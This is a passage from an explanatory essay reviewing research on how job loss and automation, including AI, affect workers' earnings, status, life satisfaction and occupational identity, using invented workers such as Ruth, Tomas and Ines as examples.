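The Swedish average includes workers who never lost a job. Suppose 20 of the 100 workers in an occupation are dismissed and lose 15% of their career earnings, while the other 80 retire, change jobs voluntarily or stay on, and lose no earnings. The average loss across all 100 is 3%, but a researcher who followed only the 20 would correctly report 15%.

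Edin and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happened. People who started in declining occupations were only very slightly more likely than others to ever register as unemployed, but much more likely to change occupation. By 2013, about 70% of the whole sample had left their 1985 occupation or stopped working, and those who started in declining occupations were about half as likely as the others to have stayed. When so many people leave anyway, an occupation can lose a third of its jobs over a generation with few dismissals.

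The Swedish comparison group also includes people who lost jobs for ordinary reasons, while the American studies of mass layoffs compare displaced workers with people who kept their jobs for years. Losing a job also reduces earnings relatively little in Sweden. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, used the same method in seven European countries and found the smallest earnings losses in Denmark and Sweden. Losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were three times as large, mainly because displaced workers there were less likely to find a new job.

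Claims that workers adjust well to new technology, or that it harms them for decades, may be about different workers. For Ruth and Tomas, who have already lost their jobs, the American studies of displacement are the better guide. For a 30-year-old claims handler who still has a job, the Swedish average is a better guide to the next three decades, provided the occupation shrinks as slowly as typing did.

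### Sudden and gradual decline

Telephone operators lost their work much faster. In the 1920s, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half of the national network, usually converting a whole small city at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) used newspaper reports and company archives to date each city's conversion, and compared converted cities with similar ones that had not converted.

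After the switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of that group's employment. But the share of young women with jobs did not fall in later cohorts, because more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Local newspapers carried about 20% more help-wanted advertisements for typists and waitresses, which suggests that employers wanted more of these workers. Some of the new jobs paid slightly less. In cities that depended on manufacturing, or that the Great Depression hit hardest, other jobs did not make up for the loss and young women's employment fell.

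The women already working as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them to the next census, ten years later, using family trees from a genealogy website because many had married and changed their names. Women whose city had switched to the new equipment were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those whose city had not. Among those who had been over 25, the switch reduced the chance of having any job by about 7 points. Operators from cities that had switched who were still working had moved, on average, to occupations that paid 5% less, compared with 8% more for those from other cities.

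These pay figures are rough. The census did not record income until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross gave each woman the typical 1940 earnings of her occupation. They could not tell whether a former operator who became a typist earned less than other typists. They did find that older workers were less able to adjust, as in the Goldman results. But in the published version of the Pennsylvania study, Jacobson and colleagues found that losses depended only slightly on age, though all their workers had spent at least six years with one employer.

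The operators also had some warning, because AT&T planned each changeover well ahead and local papers reported it. Girls still at school could choose a different course, and Feigenbaum and Gross think this notice helped later cohorts adjust. It was less useful to a woman who had been an operator for ten years and had no other trade.

The state of the economy when a job is lost matters as well as speed. Swedish workers in declining occupations lost most during the recession of the early 1990s and again after 2008. Schmieder and colleagues found that German workers' earnings losses after displacement nearly double in downturns. Goldman found that workers displaced by technology fare worse than other displaced workers, and that in a recession the gap widens by about three weeks of unemployment and 5 percentage points in the risk of leaving the labour force. Firms tend to cut routine jobs in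 recessions, so many people can lose their jobs within a few months to a technology that has been available for years.

If an insurer stops hiring trainees and lets its claims department shrink as people retire, as in the Swedish case, the pay of its current staff suffers little and most of the losses fall on the people it does not hire. Closing the department in one day would be the kind of event that the mass-layoff studies describe. AI has so far reduced junior hiring more clearly than it has caused mass layoffs, so the average experienced worker in an exposed occupation may be closer to the Swedish case for now.

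Edin and colleagues give reasons why this might not last. The declines they studied were gradual, but machine learning could replace occupations faster and leave fewer other jobs to move to. The most skilled occupations also escaped the earlier declines almost entirely. Professionals such as lawyers have spent years learning skills useful mainly in one occupation, so they could lose a larger share of their earnings than the typists did. Edin and colleagues wrote this in 2022, and AI has since improved very quickly at the work such professionals do.

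### Fewer chances to move up

People can lose future pay to technology without losing a job, if the better job they were working towards disappears. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss using career value, the total pay a worker can expect over a lifetime, given their present occupation and local labour market. Career value includes the chance of moving to other occupations and what those occupations pay, and gives less weight to pay in later years. A claims trainee on 40,000 who will probably become a manager on 70,000 therefore has a higher career value than a clerk on 42,000 who will always be a clerk.

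Petrova and colleagues used more than 18 million American résumés from 2000 to 2017 to measure how often people move between occupations, and combined this with official wage data. They estimated each area's exposure to industrial robots from its mix of industries. To separate the effect of better robots from local economic trouble, they used robot adoption in Europe, which should not depend on conditions in an American town. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered an area's career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two thirds of this came from lower wages. The rest came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, which a study of current wages would miss.

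Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost most. Beginners could still change direction, and the most senior workers were harder to replace. College graduates lost about as much as everyone else, whereas in the Goldman study their losses were about half as large as other workers'. One possible reason is that Goldman followed people who had lost a job, and a degree may help them find another. Petrova and colleagues looked at everyone in an area, including people who kept their jobs but had less chance of promotion, and a degree may help less with that.

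These effects concern industrial robots up to 2016, which explain only part of the wider decline in upward moves. Across the United States, rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value between 2000 and 2016, while poorer prospects of moving up reduced it by about $12,500. Petrova and colleagues suggest that AI could similarly block careers in office work, but say it may be too early to tell how large the effect will be.

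Suppose Ruth's insurer used to promote its best call-centre staff to claims handler. When it abolishes the claims department, a call-centre worker who was next in line keeps her job and salary but loses the raise she would have had two years later. Researchers studying displacement would not count her among the losers. They might even include her in the comparison group of similar workers who kept their jobs, and her missing raise would then make Ruth's lasting loss of earnings look smaller than it is.

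## Lower income and lower status

Ruth is back at work on four fifths of her old pay. Tomas has kept his salary, but suppose he now earns it selling phones in a shop, a job that most people rank below handling insurance claims. These losses come with the new jobs, so being back at work doesn't end them, and Ruth and Tomas may or may not get used to them. The studies that test whether people do so followed Germans and Britons whose incomes and jobs changed for many reasons between 1984 and 2019. None of the studies concerns AI.

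### Testing whether the effects fade

Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, tested whether the same people adapt to changes in income and in status. They wanted to explain a puzzle that the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. Within a country, richer people are happier than poorer people, but Americans had not become happier on average as the country grew richer. This could happen if people get used to more money but never to their rank, since economic growth can't raise everyone's rank at once.

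The researchers used the life satisfaction answers of 7,812 West Germans in the German panel, up to the year 2000. Income was the household's yearly income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for inflation. Occupational status is the standing that others attach to an occupation, and they measured it with a prestige scale by Donald Treiman, who combined surveys from about sixty countries in which people had ranked occupations. Refuse collectors score 13, managers of large companies 60 and senior government officials 71. In slightly simpler notation, the equation is:

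Sᵢₜ = α₀·yₜ + α₁·yₜ₋₁ + … + α₄·yₜ₋₄ + β₀·pₜ + β₁·pₜ₋₁ + … + β₄·pₜ₋₄ + d·Xᵢₜ + fᵢ + gₜ + eᵢₜ

Here y is the logarithm of income and p is the logarithm of the prestige score, both for this year and each of the previous four. X covers circumstances such as health, marriage and employment. f is the personal baseline, and g is whatever affected everyone that year.

If a person's income rises this year and stays higher, their satisfaction changes by α₀ this year. Next year, both current and previous-year income are higher, so the total change is α₀ + α₁. After four years, it is the sum of all five coefficients. The four lagged coefficients, α₁ to α₄, sum to zero if people don't adapt and to −α₀ if they adapt completely. The table shows the running total of the estimates for each year.

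| Years since a lasting change | Effect of income | Effect of occupational status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

About two thirds of the income effect had gone after four years. The lagged income coefficients summed to −0.15, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). The remaining effect of 0.08 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The status effect did not fade. Its lagged coefficients summed to +0.08, which was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

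All these effects are small. If Ruth lives alone and her income after tax falls by a fifth, the logarithm of her income changes by −0.22. Her life satisfaction is then about 0.05 points lower in the first year and 0.02 points lower from the fourth year on. By comparison, unemployment lowers a German man's life satisfaction by about one point.

The true effect of income may be larger, because errors in reported income and temporary changes in income pull the estimate towards zero. Two fifths of the yearly changes in the panel were smaller than 6%, and such small changes are a poor guide to the effect of a lasting 20% cut. When Di Tella and colleagues used only the income changes that came from plant closures, the coefficient rose to 3.28. But its standard error was 1.97, and a closure can hurt people in ways other than through their income, so that estimate isn't usable either.

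### How firm the contrast is

Di Tella and colleagues also compared the effects of status and income on satisfaction. In the first year, a rise in status of one standard deviation increased satisfaction as much as a rise in income of 0.52 standard deviations. Over a five-year average, the equivalent rise in income was 2.85 standard deviations, which would mean that, measured this way, status matters nearly three times as much as income in the long run.

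The 52% is the effect of one standard deviation of status (0.18 × 0.30 = 0.054) divided by the effect of one standard deviation of income (0.19 × 0.55 = 0.105). The 285% comes from 0.30 × 0.19 / 0.02, which leaves the 0.55 out of the denominator. Including it raises the figure to more than 500%.

Neither version means much, because the 0.02 in the denominator is the estimated effect of average income and has a standard error of 0.06, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.14. At the upper end, status would be worth 74% of a standard deviation of income, and at zero no amount of income could match it. Averaging over four years instead of five gives coefficients of 0.11 for status and 0.09 for income, which works out at about 67%. Because the result falls from 500% to 67% when one year of history is dropped, it can't support a claim about how much status matters compared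 with money.

The four-year version also weakens the claim that people adapt completely to income. With three lags, 0.14 of an initial 0.25 remained, and the researchers could reject complete adaptation at the 1% level. The version with four lags covers only 3,818 of the 7,812 people, because it needs an unbroken record of incomes and prestige scores. Since a prestige score requires a job, this version probably leaves out most of the long-term unemployed, whose incomes fell furthest.

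The failure to find adaptation to status doesn't establish that people don't adapt to it. In 81% of the yearly observations a person's prestige score had not changed, so the data contain less information about status than about income. To check whether this could have produced their result, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial sets of satisfaction answers in which people adapted equally to both, then ran their equation on each. In 95% of the runs, the lagged status coefficients summed to between −0.25 and +0.11. The real sum, +0.08, lies inside that range, so it could have arisen even if people adapted equally to both. A direct comparison of the two kinds of adaptation in the real data gave p = 0.07. People probably do adapt differently to income and status, but the evidence is modest.

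The results also differed between groups. Women, employees and supporters of left-wing parties adapted to income, while income had a lasting effect on men, the self-employed and supporters of conservative parties. Status had a large, lasting effect on left-wing supporters but no effect on conservative supporters after four years. Only the political difference was statistically significant at the usual level.

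### A rival explanation for the fading

In *People do Not Adapt*, Kaiser re-examined the question with German data from 1984 to 2015 and British data from 1996 to 2017, and found no adaptation to income. Kaiser attributes the earlier findings of adaptation to household size. In 2007 Di Tella and colleagues used the income of the whole household, without dividing it by the number of people who live on it. When a partner with an income moves in, household income rises and so does the number of people sharing it. Kaiser found that a larger household lowers satisfaction only slightly at first and much more as the years pass. If an equation leaves out past household size, the growing harm from a larger household looks like a fading benefit from a larger income. An earlier version, *People do not adapt to income changes* (Kaiser, 2018), lists the Di Tella study among those whose results this explains.

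Kaiser's result seriously challenges that of Di Tella and colleagues because it draws on about twice as many years of German data, adds a second country, and accounts for past values of many other circumstances, while Di Tella and colleagues accounted only for the current number of children. But an earlier British study by Clark found that people who stayed in the same job got used to changes in their pay within a year. Changes in the household are unlikely to explain that result, because a change in one person's pay has little to do with who lives in the house. Researchers have not settled whether people adapt fully to a change in income. If Kaiser is right, Ruth's small loss stays the same size for as long as her lower pay lasts.

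### When income falls

Di Tella and colleagues model a fall in income as having an equal and opposite effect to a rise of the same size. Average real income in their panel grew by 10% between 1985 and 2000, so much of the adaptation they observed was to higher income, and adapting to lower income could be harder.

There is good evidence that, at first, a fall in income hurts more than an equal rise helps. This fits loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it in 1979 to explain how people make choices, but some psychologists have since argued that it is only a mistake in prediction, because people expect a loss to feel worse than it does. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion*, by Boyce, Wood and colleagues, tested this with actual changes in income. It followed 28,723 people in the German panel from 2001 to 2009 and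 compared each year's life satisfaction with the year before, holding changes in employment, health and household constant. A one-unit rise in log income went with an increase in life satisfaction of 0.05 standard deviations, and a fall of the same size went with a decrease of 0.11.

One unit is a large change, equal to multiplying or dividing income by 2.7. For a cut the size of Ruth's, the gap between losses and gains is wider, because even a small fall in income does some fixed harm. On the German figures, she would lose about 0.06 points on the 0-to-10 scale and regain only about 0.02 if her income returned to its old level.

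In British data on 20,570 people, Boyce and colleagues found that a fall in income raised distress on a 12-item questionnaire, while a rise did not detectably lower it. Di Tella and colleagues had found a weaker version of this pattern, in which a 10% fall did as much harm as a 21% rise did good, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The difference was clear only for income changes between the current year and the next, which people may have expected.

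Boyce and colleagues compared one year with the next, so their results don't show how long the extra harm lasts. Adaptation theory predicts that it fades, but no study cited here has tested that.

### Falling into poverty

The harm from some falls in income does not fade, according to Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014) in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*. They used 28 years of the German panel, with about 440,000 answers from almost 54,000 people. They counted people as poor if their income, adjusted for household size, was less than 60% of the national median, the European Union's poverty line. About 12% of the answers came from people who were poor at the time, with incomes on average 24% below the line.

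People just under the poverty line rated their lives 0.14 points lower than they did in their own years above it. At half the line, the gap was 0.35 points, about as large as the drop after separating from a spouse. These estimates hold employment status constant, so a poor person who is also unemployed suffers the harm of unemployment on top of them.

The researchers found little sign that people's satisfaction recovered over the years they stayed poor. They tested whether this was because unhappier people stay poor longer or because of some particular cause of becoming poor, and neither explained it. They also argue that earlier results on income don't apply here, because falls into poverty are probably a small minority of all income changes. So people could adapt to income on average and still not adapt to being poor.

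The economist Amartya Sen has long warned that people who have been deprived for years may lower their desires to what they can get, and then report being satisfied although they lack food or decent clothes. This would have looked like adaptation in the German data, but the shortfall in satisfaction remained.

In Frederick and Loewenstein's formula, poverty probably has a negative c, meaning that part of its harm does not depend on what a person is used to. People can get used to a smaller holiday budget, but a flat they can't afford to heat is as cold in the third winter as in the first.

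You therefore can't tell from the size of an income cut alone whether the loss will pass. Suppose the median income is 28,000 a year, which puts the poverty line at 16,800. Ruth lives alone, and her income falls by a fifth, from 30,000 to 24,000. A part-time colleague's income also falls by a fifth, from 20,000 to 16,000, which puts her below the poverty line. Based on the German figures, the colleague would be about 0.16 points less satisfied than in her years above the line, and there is no reason to expect that gap to fade. Ruth would be about 0.05 points less satisfied at first, and her gap may shrink.

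### Other people's incomes

People can become less satisfied when others' pay rises and their own stays the same. In a study described by Di Tella and colleagues, Luttmer matched almost 9,000 Americans with average earnings in their local areas, which had about 150,000 inhabitants each. A rise in the neighbours' earnings lowered a person's happiness about as much as a similar fall in their own income. The effect was larger for people who socialised more with their neighbours, which suggests that they were comparing earnings. Clark and Oswald found in 1996 that job satisfaction also rises with a person's own income and falls when their peers' income rises.

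Kaiser tested whether people get used to this too, by estimating what similar people earn and tracking its effect over several years. They did not, and the effect may have grown over time.

Comparison with others can make a loss feel smaller or larger. If every claims handler in the country takes a pay cut, Ruth falls behind people in other occupations but not behind the colleagues she may compare herself with. If AI raises pay in some other occupations while hers stays the same, she may feel poorer each year even though her pay was never cut. Researchers who looked only at her own pay would find no loss.

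### Moving down the occupational ladder

Downward occupational mobility is a move to an occupation of lower pay, skill or class. Zhou, Zou and Williams (2024), in *Downward occupational mobility and job satisfaction*, followed employees in a British panel from 2009 to 2019. They sorted occupations into three classes, with managers and professionals at the top, clerical, craft and personal service workers in the middle, and sales staff, machine operators and unskilled workers at the bottom. They counted any move to a lower class as downward mobility and found 4,340 such moves.

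People rated their job satisfaction on a seven-point scale. In the year of the move, their ratings were about equal to their own average. Over the next four years, their ratings were below that average by 0.13, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.33 points, and in the fifth year the shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

This measure is narrower than life satisfaction. Someone can dislike their job and still be content with their life, as the Britons who took lower-paid jobs after unemployment seem to have been. The result shows that people stay dissatisfied with a worse job for several years, but not that it makes them less satisfied with their lives overall.

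The figures also combine people who were forced to move with people who chose to. Job satisfaction had been falling for three years before the move, and in the last year it was already 0.46 points below average. Many of these people may have left because they disliked their job or wanted an easier one, but the researchers had no information on why anyone moved. A claims handler who liked the work until an AI system took it over would not have had this earlier decline, so the drop for her could be larger.

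Of the 4,340 moves, 225 followed a spell of unemployment. After those moves, job satisfaction was not detectably below average in any year. A modest drop could go undetected in a group that small, but the difference between these people and the rest was statistically significant in four of the five years after the move. The researchers think people who have been unemployed compare the new job with having no job, while people who move directly compare it with the job they just left. A former manager who took a call centre job after a year out of work, for example, would compare it with unemployment rather than with managing.

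In regions with high unemployment, such as the North East of England, people minded a move down less in the first few years than people in the South East and South West did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people blame themselves less when many others around them are struggling. But satisfaction in the high-unemployment regions gradually fell further over the years, and the later drop was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Being surrounded by others in the same position may help for a while, until people notice that there is no way back up.

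If AI hits a whole occupation at once, workers would plausibly take some comfort at first from seeing others in the same position, but later lack better jobs to move to. Nobody has tested this for AI.

### The same pay and a lower standing

Tomas still earns what he used to, so his case isolates the effect of status. In the German data, changes in people's income were almost unrelated to changes in their prestige scores, so the two effects can be estimated separately. If moving from claims to phone sales lowers his score by a fifth, say from 45 to 36, Di Tella and colleagues' estimates imply that, with income held constant, his life satisfaction would fall by about 0.04 points in the first year and 0.05 from the fourth year on. That is as much as Ruth loses at first from a pay cut of a fifth, and it shows no sign of fading.

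Job satisfaction followed the same pattern in an older British panel, where people got used to a better job but not to a worse one. *When is the grass greener on the other side?*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, examined 7,422 moves to a lower occupational class and 9,213 to a higher one between 1991 and 2008. With monthly pay held constant, people who moved down were 0.07 points less satisfied with their jobs in the year of the move and 0.24 points less satisfied three years later. They were still below their average the year after that. In the same equation, a pay cut of a fifth lowers job satisfaction by only about 0.03 points. People who moved up were more satisfied at first, but the gain had gone by the third year.

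Recovery also varied widely with temperament. By the fourth year after a move down, the fifth of people most prone to worry and nervousness were 0.6 points below their average, while the calmest fifth had returned to theirs.

It is less clear that the loss of status itself does the harm. An occupation with a lower prestige score usually also offers less variety, less freedom to decide how to work and less security. In the older British panel, people also rated separate aspects of their jobs, and after a move to a lower-status job, their satisfaction with the work itself changed much as their overall job satisfaction did. Tomas may mind the dull afternoons in the shop more than what his neighbours think of his job. The studies can't separate the effect of lower status from the effect of a worse job, because nobody in them lost status while doing exactly the same work.

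AI could put many people in that situation or the opposite one. A claims handler may keep her title and salary while an AI system makes the decisions she used to make. Each occupation has a prestige score that stays fixed over time, so hers would not change, and an equation like the German one would show no loss of status. Her loss is closer to one of occupational identity than of rank.

### Which pay cuts fade

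The next table converts these estimates into point-years for a loss that lasts twenty years. That length is realistic because displaced American workers still earned well below their baseline in the second decade after a mass layoff. The results show only orders of magnitude, because they extend estimates from the first few years over two decades.

| Lasting loss | Shortfall in the first year | Shortfall after four years | Total over 20 years |
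|---|---|---|---|
| Income down a fifth, fading as Di Tella and colleagues found | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Income down a fifth, not fading, as Kaiser found | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Prestige score down a fifth, same income | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Income just under the poverty line | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| Income at half the poverty line | 0.35 | 0.35 | 7.0 |

A pay cut like Ruth's comes closest to a loss that people get over. She is still well above the poverty line, and if she does similar work and her colleagues have taken cuts too, little besides the lost money can keep hurting her. Even if Kaiser is right that the harm never fades, twenty years of it add up to about the same loss of life satisfaction as one year of unemployment causes a German man. Poverty does several times as much harm, and the panel gives no reason to expect that harm to ease while the poverty lasts. A pay cut that comes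 with a lower-ranked job falls between the two, and the lost money is probably the smaller part of the harm.

These estimates all describe a single lasting change, but adaptation theory also predicts lasting harm when pay keeps falling. Suppose a worker's monthly pay falls by 100 every year because each new AI system makes experience worth a little less. In the formula for the adaptation level, if half the gap between actual pay and the pay the worker is used to closes each year, the gap settles at 200 a month and stays there for as long as pay keeps falling.

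## Loss of occupational identity

A claims handler who keeps her job but leaves the decisions to an AI system loses some of her occupational identity, the part of a person's self-understanding that comes from their work.

Ines, another invented worker, used to translate letters for the insurer that laid off Ruth and Tomas. The insurer now uses an AI system to write the translations and has given Ines a staff job checking them. The job pays more than freelancing did, her friends see it as a promotion, and she has colleagues and regular hours for the first time in years. She has gained income, status and the latent functions of work, but she no longer translates, which she trained for and was proud of. By contrast, if Tomas never thought of himself as an insurance man, he lost standing but hardly any identity when he started selling phones.

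A survey of pay, employment and occupation would count Ines among the people who gained from AI. The studies that followed people for many years measured a related harm, not having a job when society expects one. Research on people like Ines has only just begun, and very little of it covers the same people more than once.

### Identity in an economic model

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, added a person's sense of self to the standard economic model of well-being. In their model, the well-being U of person j is:

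Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ), where Iⱼ = Iⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; cⱼ, eⱼ, P)

Here aⱼ is what the person does and a₋ⱼ is what other people do. Standard models include only these actions because they determine what the person can consume. The new term, I, is identity, which depends on the social categories c the person belongs to, how well the person's characteristics e match the ideal member of each category, and the prescriptions P for how members should behave. Belonging to a respected category can raise I, and violating the category's prescriptions lowers I. Akerlof and Kranton assume that people follow prescriptions mostly to preserve their self-image, whereas many economists had assumed that people obey norms to avoid punishment.

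Other people's behaviour can also damage a person's identity. Akerlof and Kranton ran a telephone survey about a man who teases a female carpenter he works with. Her work had not changed his, but 84% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that he teased her because he felt less masculine.

Their examples are mostly about gender, but the model extends easily to occupations. If the prescription for translators is to translate, Ines's new job raises the status of her position but breaks the prescription. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger. It also implies that she could have lost some identity without changing jobs, once her clients began producing passable letters with a chatbot.

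Researchers can use a model this flexible to explain almost any outcome after the fact, because they can always assume a category that fits. To test the model, they need a case in which a person's category changes and little else does.

### Germans who retired from unemployment

In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) use retirement to test whether unemployment hurts people because it breaks a social norm. Society expects working-age adults, but not pensioners, to have a job, so unemployed people who retire stop breaking the norm overnight, while their income and days stay much the same. If breaking the norm is what hurts, their life satisfaction should rise. People who retire from a job meet the norm before and after, so their life satisfaction should not change.

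The researchers used the German panel from 1984 to 2009 to study people aged 50 or over who retired and did not intend to work again. About 2,100 had a job until they retired, and their average life satisfaction was 7.2 both before and after. Another 696 had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring. Their average rose from 6.1 to 6.5 and stayed at about that level over the next five years.

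After accounting for changes in health, income and family, men who retired from unemployment gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from a job. Women who had been unemployed for at least a year earlier in life gained 0.36 points, while women without such a spell gained almost nothing. The norm to work is probably stronger for men, so the researchers see the larger gain among men as support for their account.

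Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report in a poster that the gain in well-being at retirement was even larger among unemployed people whose retirement was outside their control. German rules required anyone on means-tested benefits to claim a pension as soon as they qualified, so many could not have timed their retirement for when they were starting to feel better.

Extra money can't explain much of the gain either. The average income of the unemployed, adjusted for household size, rose by 6% on retirement, which Di Tella and colleagues' estimate suggests is worth little more than 0.01 points. But a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit, and nobody has to apply for jobs to keep it. Fryer argued that unemployment hurts because people can't plan, and a pensioner can plan. People who had still been looking for work shortly before they retired gained about 0.4 points more than those who had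 not, though this estimate is only borderline significant. They may have gained more because they still thought of themselves as workers or because they were glad to stop applying for jobs, but the data can't separate these explanations.

It is therefore uncertain how much of the harm of unemployment comes from lost identity, and the researchers have given three different answers. In the 2011 paper, they hold the broken norm "solely responsible" for the lasting loss of well-being. In a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists present their research, they call lost identity "the major portion" of the long-term psychological harm. On the poster, they write that it explains the loss "at least to some extent", which is the version the evidence supports.

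One reason for caution is that the last spell of unemployment before retirement was unusually mild. It lowered men's satisfaction by 0.29 points, compared with 0.64 for their other spells, so retirement removed a loss less than half the usual size. Between 1986 and 2008, unemployed Germans aged 58 or over could draw benefits without having to accept job offers, so many of these people were probably half retired already. We can't tell from these data whether a change of norm would help a 40-year-old as much.

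The 2011 paper also found that the last spell of unemployment left no scar after retirement, although Hetschko and colleagues later found one in the same panel after further adjustments. They suggest that people adapt better to widowhood than to unemployment because a death is final, whereas unemployed people may still find a job and so go on measuring their lives against having one. In their words, "it is hope that keeps them unhappy". By the same reasoning, a translator who expects her clients to come back would take longer to get over losing them than one who has concluded that they won't.

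### When other people are out of work too

If unemployment hurts because it breaks a norm, it should hurt less where many people are unemployed. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) tested this with seven years of British panel data. Unemployed people had higher well-being when more people in their region were unemployed, or when their partner or someone else in their household was. The link was far stronger for men. Clark also found that the people whose well-being fell most when they lost their jobs were the least likely to stay unemployed. Together, these results suggest that high unemployment makes joblessness easier to bear, so people are slower to leave it and unemployment stays high.

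In Germany, the gap in satisfaction between men with and without jobs also narrows when regional unemployment is high, but this is because both groups become less satisfied and the drop is larger for men with jobs. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2009), who report this in *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany*, found no such difference among women.

Hajdu and Hajdu (2020), in *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?*, list about as many later studies that contradict Clark as support him. They also point out that the usual method can confuse the effect of the unemployment rate with that of other regional differences. For example, if regions with high unemployment also happened to have kinder job centres, the benefit to unemployed people would be mistaken for an effect of the unemployment rate. Hajdu and Hajdu therefore let the harm of unemployment differ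 between regions, and tested only whether it grew or shrank as a region's own unemployment rate changed. They used about 130,000 interviews from 137 European regions between 2002 and 2017.

Contrary to Clark, they found that when unemployment in a region rose, unemployed people fell further behind employed people in life satisfaction, probably because more people were competing for fewer jobs. Their survey sampled different people each time, so the mix of unemployed people may have changed. But a downturn usually adds healthier and more skilled people to the unemployed, which should have narrowed the gap.

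Hajdu and Hajdu conclude that the unemployment rate is a poor measure of the norm to work, not that the norm is unimportant. Some researchers have measured it more directly. In Switzerland, Stutzer and Lalive used local votes on cutting unemployment benefits, and found a smaller gap in well-being between unemployed and employed people where voters supported the cuts less. By contrast, Howley and Knight report that a study of 45 countries by Stam and colleagues found that a strong norm lowered the well-being of retirees and of disabled men without jobs, relative to people in work, but not that of the unemployed. If the norm harms retirees, retirement can't free people from it as completely as the German account assumes.

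Some of the harm probably comes from the social norm that people should work, but high unemployment doesn't reliably make losing a job easier to bear. If AI puts a large share of a town's office workers out of work, each of them may feel less ashamed but also have a much worse chance of finding another job.

### What closures show about losing a trade

All these studies concern a norm that any job satisfies, including Tomas's in the phone shop and Ines's at her screen. The studies don't show whether losing a particular craft does lasting harm.

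The German retirees provide indirect evidence that people can stop doing their life's work without becoming less satisfied. The 2,100 who retired from a job gave up their occupation entirely, and their average satisfaction did not change. But they had reached an age when people are expected to retire, and had accepted that they would not go back. Retirees can also keep identifying with their old occupation, as a retired translator does if she still calls herself a translator.

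Occupations that collapsed should give better evidence. Britain closed most of its coal mines in little more than a decade, and more than 200,000 miners, almost nine in ten, lost their jobs. Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2022) found in *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* that a year later, displaced miners' wages were 40% lower and their earnings 80% to 90% lower. After fifteen years, their pay was still well below what it would have been. *Health and mass unemployment events*, a review of mass layoffs, reports that the odds of people rating their health as less than good were 1.24 times as high ten to twenty years after coal-mine closures. If 30 in 100 people would have rated their health that way anyway, about 35 in 100 would do so after a closure.

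A former miner who is still unhappy fifteen years after the mine closed may be unhappy for reasons other than no longer being a miner. To isolate the effect of losing the occupation, researchers would need to study former miners who earn as much as before and are just as healthy, and whose satisfaction was recorded before the closure. Earnings records aren't enough because they don't measure health or satisfaction.

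Working somewhere for many years doesn't always make the job part of someone's identity. *The interplay between structure and agency* reports on interviews with 33 Australians who had lost their jobs in a closure at Mitsubishi, a car maker, after a median of 19 years at the company. A small number described changes for the better. Two were glad to be out of the foundry and its poor conditions, and three had more time for their children or more flexible days.

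*Unemployment and Subjective Well-Being*, which uses 14 waves of a British panel survey, reports that the harm from becoming unemployed depended on the kind of work people had and was greatest for the middle classes. Attachment to the work may be part of the reason, but class is also linked to pay, working conditions and neighbours' expectations.

### Keeping the job and losing the craft

Workers have lost the skilled part of their work before without losing their jobs. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) notes that when machines changed coal mining in the 1950s, Trist and Bamforth found anxiety and a loss of meaning among the miners, whose roles had depended on the old way of working. Decades later, Barley found that CT scanners changed whose expertise counted in radiology departments and how the staff saw themselves.

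Alami and colleagues interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company, one year after it began promoting AI tools. Almost nobody opposed the tools, but several feared losing the part of the job they liked and spending their days reviewing code instead of building things. "I did not go to university to do this," one said. The company graded staff on a five-level scale of AI use. A participant described a developer who had written no code in the past month. One person often programmed without AI to keep up the skill, while another had come to see the job as delivering software, regardless of who or what writes the code.

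The study shows that such losses happen, but not how common they are or how long they last. The researchers were looking for psychological costs, asked about concerns, and spoke to people at one company. Twelve participants later read a report of the findings and mostly recognised their own experience in it, which makes the descriptions more credible but doesn't resolve the study's other limits.

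Other programmers like working with AI. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 on their work with AI agents, which write and change code on instruction. The developers enjoyed using agents and kept the design decisions for themselves. The two studies are compatible if what matters is how much of the craft remains. A developer who decides how a program should work and has an agent write the code keeps much more of the craft than one who only approves finished code. Researchers are only starting to examine the shift from writing code to approving it. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) sets out a plan to study what happens to developers' identities if they become testers of code that AI writes.

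Mao and Zheng (2025), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, interviewed 41 translators in spring 2025, nearly all Chinese. Twenty-six reported little disruption to their professional identity, ten said that AI was eroding it, and five were redefining it. Many of the 26 had already spent years correcting machine translations, or used AI only for routine tasks. About half of the translators described their role the same way before and after AI. Most of the others chose flattering new terms such as "gatekeepers" or "word surgeons", but beginners were more likely to call themselves something like "word babysitters".

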